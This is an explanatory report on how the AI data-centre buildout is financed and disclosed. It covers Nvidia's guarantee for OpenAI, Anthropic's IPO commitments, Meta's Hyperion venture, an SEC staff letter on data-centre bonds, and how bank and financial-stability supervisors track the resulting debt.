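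At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had $91 billion of liabilities on its balance sheet. The notes to its financial statements listed three times as much, $279 billion, in supply and capacity commitments, and $29 billion in cloud agreements. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* also highlighted both figures. Another $56 billion of commitments supported customers: $36 billion to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies, and $20 billion for data centres that Nvidia had leased for about 15 years and expected to pass on to others. Nearly half of the $56 billion falls due in Nvidia's 2032 financial year or later.

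Nvidia lists these customer commitments by year, but companies have some freedom in how they present such sums. Until 2021, the SEC required annual reports to include a table of contractual obligations by due date. It dropped this requirement, partly because much of the information appeared elsewhere in the accounts, and now asks companies to discuss their material cash needs. The change makes it harder to compare companies' obligations.

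### Nvidia's filing of 17 August 2026

Large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file the quarterly report, so a contract signed on the first day of a quarter could go undisclosed for more than four months. Form 8-K shortens this delay for certain events, including signing a binding material contract, which a company must report within four business days. Item 2.03 of the form covers new debts and guarantees. For a guarantee, the company must state the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover from others, and describe any right to recover.

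Companies do not normally have to file the form for negotiations or non-binding letters of intent. Investors therefore learned from a newspaper in July that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for OpenAI. Nvidia did not have to file until it signed the Ohio contracts on 17 August.

Nvidia disclosed the size of the guarantee, $105 billion, in an 8-K that Colette Kress, then its finance chief, signed. Its press release the same day gave sums for its investment in SB Energy ($1.5 billion), the new regional grid equipment (at least $4.2 billion) and a community fund ($80 million), but described the guarantee, which was 70 times the size of the investment, only as "credit support". Jensen Huang's essay about the project also left out the sum, as The State of AI pointed out.

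| Document | Date | What a reader could learn about Nvidia's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | 17 August | "Credit support" for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest |
| Form 8-K | 17 August | Residual-value guarantees, the $105 billion cap and OpenAI's duty to reimburse Nvidia |
| Form 10-Q | 26 August | When each guarantee starts and can end, and Nvidia's total exposure of $108.5 billion |
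| Contract attached to the 10-Q | 26 August | Which costs the guaranteed value covers and what happens after a default |

The cap on Nvidia's guarantee changes how an investor should see the company, and without Item 2.03 Nvidia could have waited nine days longer to publish it. Nvidia could fairly object that the cap is a poor guide to what it will pay, and that a $105 billion headline would have alarmed people unnecessarily. Universal Asset Owners stresses that the guarantee is not a debt on Nvidia's balance sheet today.

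Companies may black out parts of a contract that they keep confidential and consider immaterial. The Energy Mag found that Nvidia removed the tenant's name from the contract attached to its quarterly report. The report itself identifies the customer as an OpenAI affiliate. Outsiders cannot judge whether the other deletions matter, because the company first decides what is immaterial and the SEC checks only some filings.

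### Private companies in other companies' filings

A private company files none of these reports unless it has many shareholders, generally 2,000 or more. It can raise billions from investment funds and wealthy people under exemptions from the usual rules, and those investors see whatever the company agrees to show them. OpenAI is in this position, and so was Anthropic until November 2026.

Outsiders can still find some of a private company's commitments in the filings of its listed suppliers and investors. Cape Fear Advisors did this for Anthropic in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The data-centre company TeraWulf had reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. Amazon's quarterly report recorded $8 billion invested in Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Details of the vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic were scattered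 across four other companies' filings. But a CoreWeave contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion appeared only in a press release and in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

Suppliers' disclosures miss some contracts because each supplier reports what matters to its own investors. This method also depends on the supplier being listed. The terms of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX became public only when SpaceX prepared to sell shares. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The filing also showed that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic had firmly committed to only about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion of the $45 billion in the headline.

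### The listing documents of SpaceX and Anthropic

An S-1 must include audited accounts, a description of the business and its risks, and the company's material contracts. SEC staff comment on drafts and can ask for more information. They check whether the disclosure is adequate but give no opinion on whether the shares, or the spending plans behind them, are sensible.

A company may submit its drafts confidentially, but it must publish them at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents itself to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

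SpaceX published its S-1 in May 2026. In the first quarter, the company spent $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital expenditure on AI, and its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The filing also showed that SpaceX and Tesla had still not settled the financial terms, the ownership of intellectual property or the length of their collaboration on Terafab, two months after Musk had presented the project on stage, Electrek reported.

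Anthropic announced its confidential draft on 1 June 2026 in Anthropic (2026). Three different totals for its commitments then became public within six weeks:

| Date | Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Six partners, from a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw | CNA |
| 26 October | Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's own estimate, because Anthropic blacked out the total in its public S-1 | IBTimes UK |
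| 10 November | $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, from the amended S-1 | EconoTimes |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* breaks down the September figure, listing $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected to Broadcom. These four total $413.7 billion, the 80% that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, or that it generally cannot cancel. The other 20% is up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic wrote of the Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

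The totals grew partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts through the summer, and partly because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that MarketWatch's estimate mixes fixed payments with potential spending, and the November total counts every supplier and landlord.

The amended filing also shows when the money is due. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year, while revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out a related problem, that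 Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Anthropic argues in its defence that computing capacity is scarce and that a developer without it cannot grow. Its accounts partly support this. It spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of its $8.9 billion computing bill went to training, research and internal use, which it could cut more easily than service to customers. But it did not break down its capacity by type of chip or in gigawatts, or disclose how it divides computing between research and customers. Investors therefore cannot work out how much revenue a given contract could support.

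Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, nine days after it published the total. The company still sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. That comes to about $79 billion, slightly more than it owed for the next 12 months.

### OpenAI's confidential filing

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft S-1, which the public has not seen. The company announced the filing on 8 June 2026 because it expected the news to leak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI also said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

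Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the timing was ill-advised because of the work AI safety required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was raising about $30 billion privately, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. In early December 2026, its S-1 registration statement was still confidential.

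The public therefore knows OpenAI's commitments from Altman's remarks, leaked presentations and the filings of companies such as Nvidia and SB Energy. Outsiders don't know what share of these commitments OpenAI could cancel, the figure that made it possible to interpret Anthropic's $518 billion. An S-1 would probably also show why OpenAI's planned spending to 2030 rose from $600 billion to $856 billion within months, and how much of the increase came from a change of definition. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, the 15-day rule could leave the public only a few weeks to study the answers before trading starts, compared with the 24 days Anthropic allowed.

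### How Hyperion stays off Meta's balance sheet

Listed companies can also keep large debts out of their main accounts, quite legally. Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-known example. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment. Meta's announcement set out an arrangement that works as follows:

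1. Meta puts the land and the unfinished buildings into the joint venture, which is a special-purpose vehicle.
2. Blue Owl's funds take 80% of it and contribute about $7 billion in cash. Meta keeps 20% and receives a one-off payment of $3 billion.
3. Blue Owl's side borrows much of the remaining money by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors.
4. Meta manages the construction and later the property.
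5. Once the campus is ready, Meta rents all of it for four years, with options to extend.
6. For the first 16 years, Meta gives a residual-value guarantee, up to a fixed limit, in case it leaves.

The four-year lease lets Meta leave early, and the guarantee reassures bondholders who will still be owed money long after year four. If Meta had borrowed the money itself, the whole debt would have appeared among its liabilities.

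Whether it must appear there anyway depends on consolidation, the rule that a parent company adds the debts of entities it controls to its own. Owning a majority normally settles the question. American rules have a further test for entities whose formal ownership says little about who is really in charge, and regulators tightened it after the energy company Enron hid debts in partnerships and collapsed in 2001. Under this test a company must consolidate such an entity, called a variable interest entity, if it has both:

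- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic results, and
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta's 20% stake and its guarantee expose it to potentially significant losses, so it must consolidate the venture if it also has power over it. Meta does not consolidate the venture, which implies that it judged itself to lack that power. The ownership structure supports this view, since Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture and a tenant does not normally control its landlord. But Meta oversees construction and is the only tenant, and its decision to stay or leave will largely determine what the campus is worth. Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal questioned Meta's judgment in November 2025. The rules leave room for either answer, which is a concern when $27 billion is involved.

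A second judgment affects how much debt appears when the lease begins. A tenant records the rent it expects to pay over the lease term, converted to its value today. The term includes an extension only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use it. With a hypothetical rent of $3 billion a year and an interest rate of 6%, four years of rent are worth about $10.4 billion today, and 20 years about $34.4 billion. The amounts differ even though the campus and the likely length of Meta's stay are the same in both cases. The guarantee adds to the liability only if Meta thinks it will probably have to pay.

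A careful reader can still learn a good deal from Meta's accounts. Meta reports its stake in the venture as an asset and includes signed leases in the notes before they begin. It must also describe its involvement with any variable interest entity it does not consolidate and state its maximum exposure to loss. The venture's balance sheet and the bonds are missing, because the bondholders bought them in a private sale and the venture has no duty to file public reports. Anyone who compares only the balance sheet totals of Meta and a rival that borrowed directly will get the wrong impression of which owes more.

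The SEC's accountants are dealing with many questions about such structures. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026) reports that Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, told a conference that they reinforce "the importance of clear disclosure". She wanted investors to understand how the pieces of a transaction fit together.

### The SEC staff letter of July 2026

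Data-centre owners also borrow through securitisation, in which a special-purpose vehicle holds assets and sells bonds that it repays with the money those assets bring in. Issuers have sold more than $50 billion of data-centre bonds since the first such deal in 2018. It was unclear whether the extra rules for asset-backed securities applied to these bonds, so the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff on 23 July 2026. Six days later, the staff replied that bonds of the type the firm described "are not asset-backed securities", as quoted in The Standard's *US SEC exempts certain data center bonds from key securitization rules*.

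Whether a financing vehicle's bonds count as asset-backed securities depends on a definition in the Securities Exchange Act. According to the law firm Dechert, the definition has two parts. The vehicle must hold a self-liquidating financial asset, meaning one that "by its terms converts into cash payments within a finite time period", and payments to bondholders must depend primarily on the cash from that asset.

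A mortgage passes both tests. The borrower repays it over an agreed period and then it no longer exists. A data centre still stands after the bonds are repaid, and may be worth more than before. Its customer contracts are financial assets, but the owner has to pay for electricity, repairs and insurance out of the income from them, and has to find new customers when they expire, so the amount left for bondholders depends on how well the business is run. A vehicle's bonds are therefore asset-backed securities if it holds a mortgage on the data centre, but in the staff's view they are not if it owns the data centre itself.

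The following rules then fall away:

| Rule | What it requires for asset-backed securities |
|---|---|
| Regulation RR | The sponsor, the company behind the deal, keeps at least 5% of the credit risk (risk retention) |
| Rule 192 | Those who arrange or sell the deal avoid transactions that create a material conflict of interest with its investors |
| Rule 15Ga-1 | Regular reports on demands that the seller buy back assets that were not as promised |
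| Rule 15Ga-2 | Publication of outside due-diligence findings at least five business days before the first sale |

The ban on fraud still applies, as do the rules on registering securities or qualifying for an exemption.

### The limits of the letter

The letter expresses the views of SEC staff, and the commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it. It has "no legal force or effect" and depends on the facts that Latham presented, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. The commissioners could take a different view later. The contracts of existing vehicles may also include the old requirements, and those terms stay until the parties change them, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

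Two limits matter especially for AI. Latham's letter lists buildings, power systems, cooling and land among the assets, but not chips, which together with servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost of a new site. Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* (2026) warns that loans on chips often rely on leases and rental payments, which may count as self-liquidating. Dechert adds that a vehicle is more likely to fall under the asset-backed rules if its income comes mainly from long leases and its manager has little to decide. A campus with one tenant for 20 years, like OpenAI's in Ohio, is closer to that case than an ordinary data centre with many customers.

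### Arguments over the letter

Latham & Watkins, which has advised on nearly all of these deals and so has a stake in the market, set out the main case for the change in *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026). Issuers had followed the rules only out of caution, at some cost. Their sponsors typically keep 30% or more of the risk anyway, at least six times the legal requirement.

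Congress ordered risk retention after the 2008 financial crisis because lenders had made bad mortgages and sold them on, leaving the losses to others. Dechert reasons that the sponsor of a data-centre deal is closer to a borrower than a lender. The sponsor raises money on a building that it continues to own and run, so it has its own reason to care whether the building earns money.

That reason weakens as the owner's stake shrinks. Investors generally have no claim on the sponsor beyond the securitised assets. Orion Mountainspring, a securitisation lawyer at the firm Orrick, told CNBC that the letter gives sponsors a chance to lower the equity in their deals over time. Mountainspring meant this as good news for sponsors, but it could increase bondholders' losses. If a data centre worth $1 billion lost 40% of its value, bondholders would be short by $100 million if the deal had $700 million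 of bonds, the most these deals usually allow, and by $350 million if it had $950 million.

The old rule would have allowed a deal much like the second one. Investors and rating agencies required the 30% cushion, and they can keep requiring it. Losing the 5% minimum therefore changes little by itself, but if competition for deals shrinks the cushion, that minimum will no longer limit how far it can fall.

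The loss of the other rules is harder to dismiss. Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) said the change could lead to more debt sales. More sales would bring in buyers with less experience of data centres, who gain most from published due diligence. The risks are also harder to assess than those of a mortgage, since they include the power supply, cooling, new technology and the renewal of customer contracts. Large investors can demand this information privately, but it may not reveal an arranger who profits if the bonds fail. Rule 192 protects against that conflict of interest. In 2010 Goldman Sachs paid $550 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about a mortgage deal whose assets a hedge fund had helped to choose while betting against them.

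Dechert took the speed of the reply as a sign that the staff treat data-centre finance as a priority. A formal rule change would normally have given investors a chance to comment first. The staff published no reasoning of their own, so critics can respond only to Latham's reasoning.

The letter's importance will depend partly on Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion with investment firms and banks. Nvidia has not said whether any of that will involve securitisation. Seth Messner, a lawyer at Katten Muchin Rosenman, told CNBC that the guidance sounds applicable if it does. However, Nvidia's plan centres on computing hardware, which the letter does not cover.

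## How financial supervisors track the debt

Financial supervisors try to prevent losses on many loans at once from bringing down the banks, insurers and funds that made them, whereas disclosure rules protect the buyers of particular shares or bonds. Data-centre debt has recently grown large enough to concern supervisors. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November. This debt rose from under 6% to about 31% of new investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

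### Who lends

A developer usually starts with a construction loan from a group of banks. When the building is finished and a tenant is paying rent, the developer repays the banks by selling bonds or taking a longer loan from other investors. A project can have both senior lenders, who are repaid first, and junior lenders, who charge more interest because they are repaid later. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment companies that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt.

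| Lender | Whose money it is | Main American supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Depositors and bondholders | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Reserve and others |
| Life insurers | Policyholders | State insurance departments |
| Bond funds | Savers | SEC |
| Business development companies | Shareholders | SEC |
| Private credit funds | Pension funds, insurers, wealthy people | SEC, through the fund's manager |

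Bank and insurance supervisors check whether firms could survive large losses. The SEC deals mainly with disclosure and conduct, though it also limits borrowing by some funds. Pension savers can be exposed to the same few tenants several times over, because one pension fund may own data-centre bonds, invest in a private credit fund and hold a contract with a life insurer, all of which depend on those tenants.

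EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed's count for the largest American bank holding companies includes credit to big technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved. A bank that lends to a private credit fund can therefore be exposed to data centres even if it never lent to one. A year earlier, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) found that bank lending to other financial firms was growing most notably in a category that includes special-purpose vehicles.

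Nvidia's preliminary $500 billion financing plan would draw on many of the same lenders. If the whole sum became debt, it would equal nearly three-quarters of the debt companies issued for advanced computing in 2026 up to October.

### The $38 billion loan package

Banks have already had trouble passing on loans of this size. JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG spent months trying to distribute parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. Some banks reportedly tried to sell their parts at a discount to non-bank buyers.

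The banks wanted to sell the debt because of concentration limits, which cap how much a bank may have at stake with one borrower or industry. American law generally limits a national bank's loans to one borrower to 15% of its capital, or 25% if easily sold collateral such as listed securities covers the extra amount. Data centres are hard to sell, so a bank with $100 billion of capital could generally lend one developer up to $15 billion. Loans to separate companies can count together if banks expect the same source to repay them, so a developer cannot always avoid the limit by setting up a new company for each site. Banks also set lower limits of their own, which were the ones they were reaching.

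The banks deserve credit for becoming cautious before any supervisor ordered them to. But a bank that sells a loan only moves the risk to someone else, who may be harder to supervise.

Banks can also keep their loans and sell part of the risk through a significant risk transfer. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of data-centre loans and pays investors to bear the first $1 billion of losses. A loss of $600 million then costs the bank only the fee, while a loss of $2.5 billion costs it $1.5 billion plus the fee. The method works best for portfolios of many small loans, which rarely all go bad at once. If the $10 billion consists of five equal loans and the bank recovers only half of one, that loss alone uses up the protection.

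Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data-centre risk transfers riskier than typical ones. The loans depend on a handful of operators, and a construction project can fail or go far over budget. Investors may also have borrowed from a bank to buy the risk, which returns part of it to the banking system. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) includes a study of how far banks rely on such investors.

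### One missed rent payment

Suppose a campus cost $10 billion. Its owner put in $2 billion, a private credit fund lent $2 billion as the junior lender, and banks lent $6 billion as senior lenders. The banks then paid investors to bear the first $0.6 billion of their losses. If the only tenant, an AI developer, stops paying rent, the loss travels as follows:

1. The landlord uses its reserves and calls on any guarantor. If the guarantor is strong and pays in full, the lenders lose nothing.
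2. Without a guarantor, the landlord runs short of cash. The loan contracts usually direct what is left to the banks, so the private credit fund stops receiving interest first.
3. The landlord looks for a new tenant. The rent it can get determines what the campus is now worth, and so who loses.
4. The fund may need cash to repay its own bank loans or investors who want to withdraw. It sells other loans or restricts withdrawals, which brings in pension funds and borrowers with no connection to the campus.
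5. Other lenders see the default and charge more for data-centre loans, or stop making them.

The losses in step 3, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Value of the campus afterwards | Owner loses | Fund loses | Risk-transfer investors lose | Banks lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In practice, losses would often stop before they reached the lenders. At Abilene, Oracle stands between OpenAI and the landlord, so Oracle would take the first loss if OpenAI stopped paying. The lenders would be at risk only if Oracle could not pay either. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee would cover part of the loss. A smaller cloud company with no guarantor would pass the loss on almost at once.

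### What bank examiners can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including JPMorgan's main bank. Its examiners can read loan files, challenge the value a bank puts on its collateral and order it to stop an unsafe practice. On 13 November 2026 the OCC cautioned that banks financing the AI buildout could face credit risks from opaque funding, hardware that loses value quickly and opposition to data-centre projects (Hill 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

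In the earlier one-gigawatt example, the borrower still owes about $21 billion of the $32.3 billion equipment loan after two years. If newer chips have halved the value of the old ones by then, the collateral is worth about $16 billion, and a lender that seized it would be $5 billion short. Opposition to data centres can hurt a lender even sooner, because a half-built one earns no rent. In April 2026, only the governor's veto stopped a moratorium on large data centres that Maine's legislature had passed, The Decoder reported.

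The OCC was calmer about banks in general. Its half-yearly risk report, dated 12 November, described credit risk as modest overall and bank profits as the strongest in more than two decades, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026). A few banks can still have too many AI loans while the average bank is healthy. In the spring, the OCC had noted growing lending to private credit funds and "an increase in concentrations at some banks" in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026).

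The OCC has written a definition of unsafe or unsound practices into its rules, and says this and other changes focus its supervision on material financial risk. The effect will depend largely on how examiners apply that definition to a large data-centre loan whose borrower is still paying. The OCC has no authority over the insurers and private credit funds that buy the debt banks sell.

### The Oversight Council and the senators' letter

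Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for risks that cross the boundaries between agencies. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the SEC are among its members. It has three main powers:

- It can gather data through the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can subpoena financial companies.
- It can recommend stricter rules to the agencies that supervise particular firms.
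- It can designate a non-bank financial company as important to the whole system, which puts that company under Federal Reserve supervision.

A company counts as financial only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities. The Council therefore could not designate OpenAI, Oracle or Nvidia, however large their leases and guarantees, but it could designate a big insurer or private credit firm. It has rarely done so. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and none still had that status by late 2018.

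On 22 January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and three other Senate Democrats asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to open an investigation (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urged by Warren to Probe ‘Opaque’ Data Center Financings*, 2026). They wrote in their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that AI companies used to invest their own profits or money from selling shares but were now turning to "complex and opaque debt markets". They also argued that spending seemed to far exceed realistic near-term demand for AI.

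The senators wanted the Council to require private credit funds and other non-banks to provide data, study how AI debt connects financial firms, and use its powers before any bubble burst. They asked for confirmation of a formal investigation by 13 February, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation into AI Debt Risks*.

Warren never received that confirmation, according to a Senate Banking Committee (2026) statement of 11 June, which gives her side of the exchange. She had written again in May, to Bessent and the SEC's chairman, complaining of a "belated yet tepid acknowledgment of risk" in private credit, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Bessent, Atkins* (2026). She then proposed the AI Bubble Transparency Act, which would require the Treasury to collect the data and the Council to make recommendations based on it.

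Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the months after the senators wrote, which weakens their claim about demand in one respect. Their request does not depend on that claim, because the data would reassure lenders if demand is strong, and supervisors will need to know who holds the loans if it is weak.

### Warnings from central banks

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and can make large banks hold more capital. Its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* is a public assessment and is not binding. The November 2026 edition added a section on debt in the data-centre buildout. For Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees.

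This $3 trillion appears to exclude the companies' ordinary debt, because the two parts alone exceed $3 trillion and Fed governor Michael Barr described the sum as off-balance-sheet obligations. Some news reports, such as *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), treat it as including that debt, though. Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

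The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay. It exceeds the present value of those promises because the Fed did not discount future payments. However, the Fed's published series ends with the second quarter of 2026, before Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee in August, and the seven companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Barr set out the dangers in Milan on 16 November in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech in a year to deal only with AI. On the same day, the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that its staff had begun modelling scenarios ranging from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. Of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring survey. Some meant AI-driven cyberattacks or high share prices,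 so the result does not measure concern about debt alone.

European supervisors are watching this debt partly because the large technology companies now also borrow in euros. In its November review, the ECB warned that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside finance, mostly debt.

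International bodies have looked mainly at lenders other than banks. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion in exposure to non-bank financial firms of all kinds, around 9% of their loans on average. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, estimated private credit lending to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of large economies, can recommend rules but relies on national authorities to enforce them.

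### Whether the losses could spread

The most reassuring argument is that the hyperscalers, at the top of the chain, had less need to borrow because of their strong cash flow, at least until 2026, according to the Fed's report as summarised by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The telecommunications companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s depended more heavily on debt, and many failed when demand fell short. Barr said that the hyperscalers had not yet passed those companies in spending or borrowing but "may do so soon", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is also catching up with the cash from their operations, which weakens the argument.

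Banks also look able to cope with direct losses. Their exposure is nearly $1 trillion, compared with more than $13 trillion of loans at all American commercial banks. A 10% loss on that exposure would be about $100 billion, and American banks earned about $268 billion in 2024. Banks report capital close to record levels, which Barr called a "bulwark against spillovers". Losses would not be spread evenly, so one or two banks with large concentrations could be in trouble even if the system as a whole was not.

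Strong tenants and guarantors also protect lenders, but their commitments are included in the $3 trillion. Schroeder reported that the Fed noted the big companies could absorb losses in a downturn, and that their exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets indicate. This protection, like Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, is weakest in a general slump.

Barr was less worried about loans than about shares, because debt still finances a limited part of the boom. Hedge funds borrow from large dealers to buy shares, and their leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, Yicai reported. A fund with $100 million of its own money might borrow $300 million to hold $400 million of AI shares. If the shares fall 10%, the holding is worth $360 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $60 million. To return to holding shares worth four times its own money, the fund has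 to sell $120 million of them, a third of its holding. Such sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell, which Barr called "self-reinforcing fire sales". People who lost money would also spend less, and companies would cut investment.

Borrowers could have trouble refinancing even if AI use doesn't slump. Moody's, the credit rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. A developer with a paying tenant can still default if nobody will lend it enough to repay the old loan. After a recent selloff, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt, and some companies shelved bond sales.

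On this evidence, data-centre loans seem unlikely to cause a bank crisis directly at present. A sharp fall in share prices and a freeze in lending to weaker developers is more plausible, and would affect many people outside the industry. The risks could change quickly because so much of the debt is less than two years old.

### What supervisors cannot see

The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing is outstanding, but says private credit deals make the full total harder to measure. Private loans have no public price, so a lender can keep one on its books at nearly full value while the borrower's finances weaken. After several resales and risk transfers, there may be no single agency that knows who would bear a loss. Barr said that investors tend to sell more heavily when they cannot tell "where risk resides".

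Supervisors also lack a shared list of tenants. An OCC examiner can find out how much one national bank has lent to sites that depend on OpenAI. A state insurance department can ask the same of an insurer, if it knows to ask. Adding up the exposure of every bank, insurer and fund to OpenAI would take a joint effort, including help from MUFG's main supervisor in Japan.

The Office of Financial Research could demand much of this information from lenders. It cannot subpoena the tenants, because they are not financial companies, so supervisors assessing whether OpenAI can pay its rent would have to rely on whatever OpenAI has shown its lenders.

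## Subsidies, guarantees and the question of a bailout

Supervisors learn about a tenant such as OpenAI mostly through its lenders, but an agency that pays part of a project's cost can demand information directly from the company and set terms before paying. American officials generally cannot tell a company how many data centres or fabs to build, so much of their influence over private plans comes from the support they can give or withhold. Some forms of public support give officials much more influence than others.

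| Form | What the public gives | What officials can ask for in return |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash, usually in instalments | Construction milestones, limits on the company's conduct, repayment if it breaks them |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill | Only what the statute requires |
| Loan or guarantee | Money, or a promise to repay the lender | Collateral, fees, concessions from other creditors, a share of later gains |
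| Land and power | A site, electricity or both | Lease terms and a choice of tenant |
| Share stake | Cash for shares | Votes, information and a share of profits, unless the agreement gives them up |

An agency has the most influence over a company before it pays, but a tax credit gives officials little room to bargain because any company that meets the legal requirements can claim it. The federal credit for chip factories pays back 35% of the qualifying investment, and the law as passed in 2022 required construction to begin by the end of 2026. If the whole $16.8 billion first phase of Terafab qualified, SpaceX could claim about $5.9 billion, nearly 200 times the $30 million that Texas promised after negotiating with the company.

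### The conditions on CHIPS Act grants

That credit comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which also set aside about $52 billion, largely for grants, to bring chipmaking back to the United States. The Commerce Department negotiated each grant and paid it in instalments as the company finished buildings or started production. Recipients also accepted limits on their wider conduct:

- **Expansion in China.** For ten years a recipient may not materially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions for older types of chip. Commerce's 2023 rules allow an existing advanced fab to add no more than 5% to its capacity. A company that breaks the limit may have to repay the whole grant.
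- **Share buybacks.** A recipient may not spend the grant on dividends or on buying back its own shares. A company could get round this by spending the grant on a fab and its own cash on buybacks, so Commerce also pressed applicants to give up buybacks for a time. TSMC agreed to do so for five years, with exceptions.
- **Profit sharing.** A company with a grant above $150 million had to pay the government part of its earnings from the project if they far exceeded its own forecast. The payments could not exceed 75% of the grant.

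The limit on China has proved the most durable, because Congress wrote it into the statute and applied a similar one to the tax credit. Profit sharing was the Commerce Department's own policy, so the department could negotiate it away.

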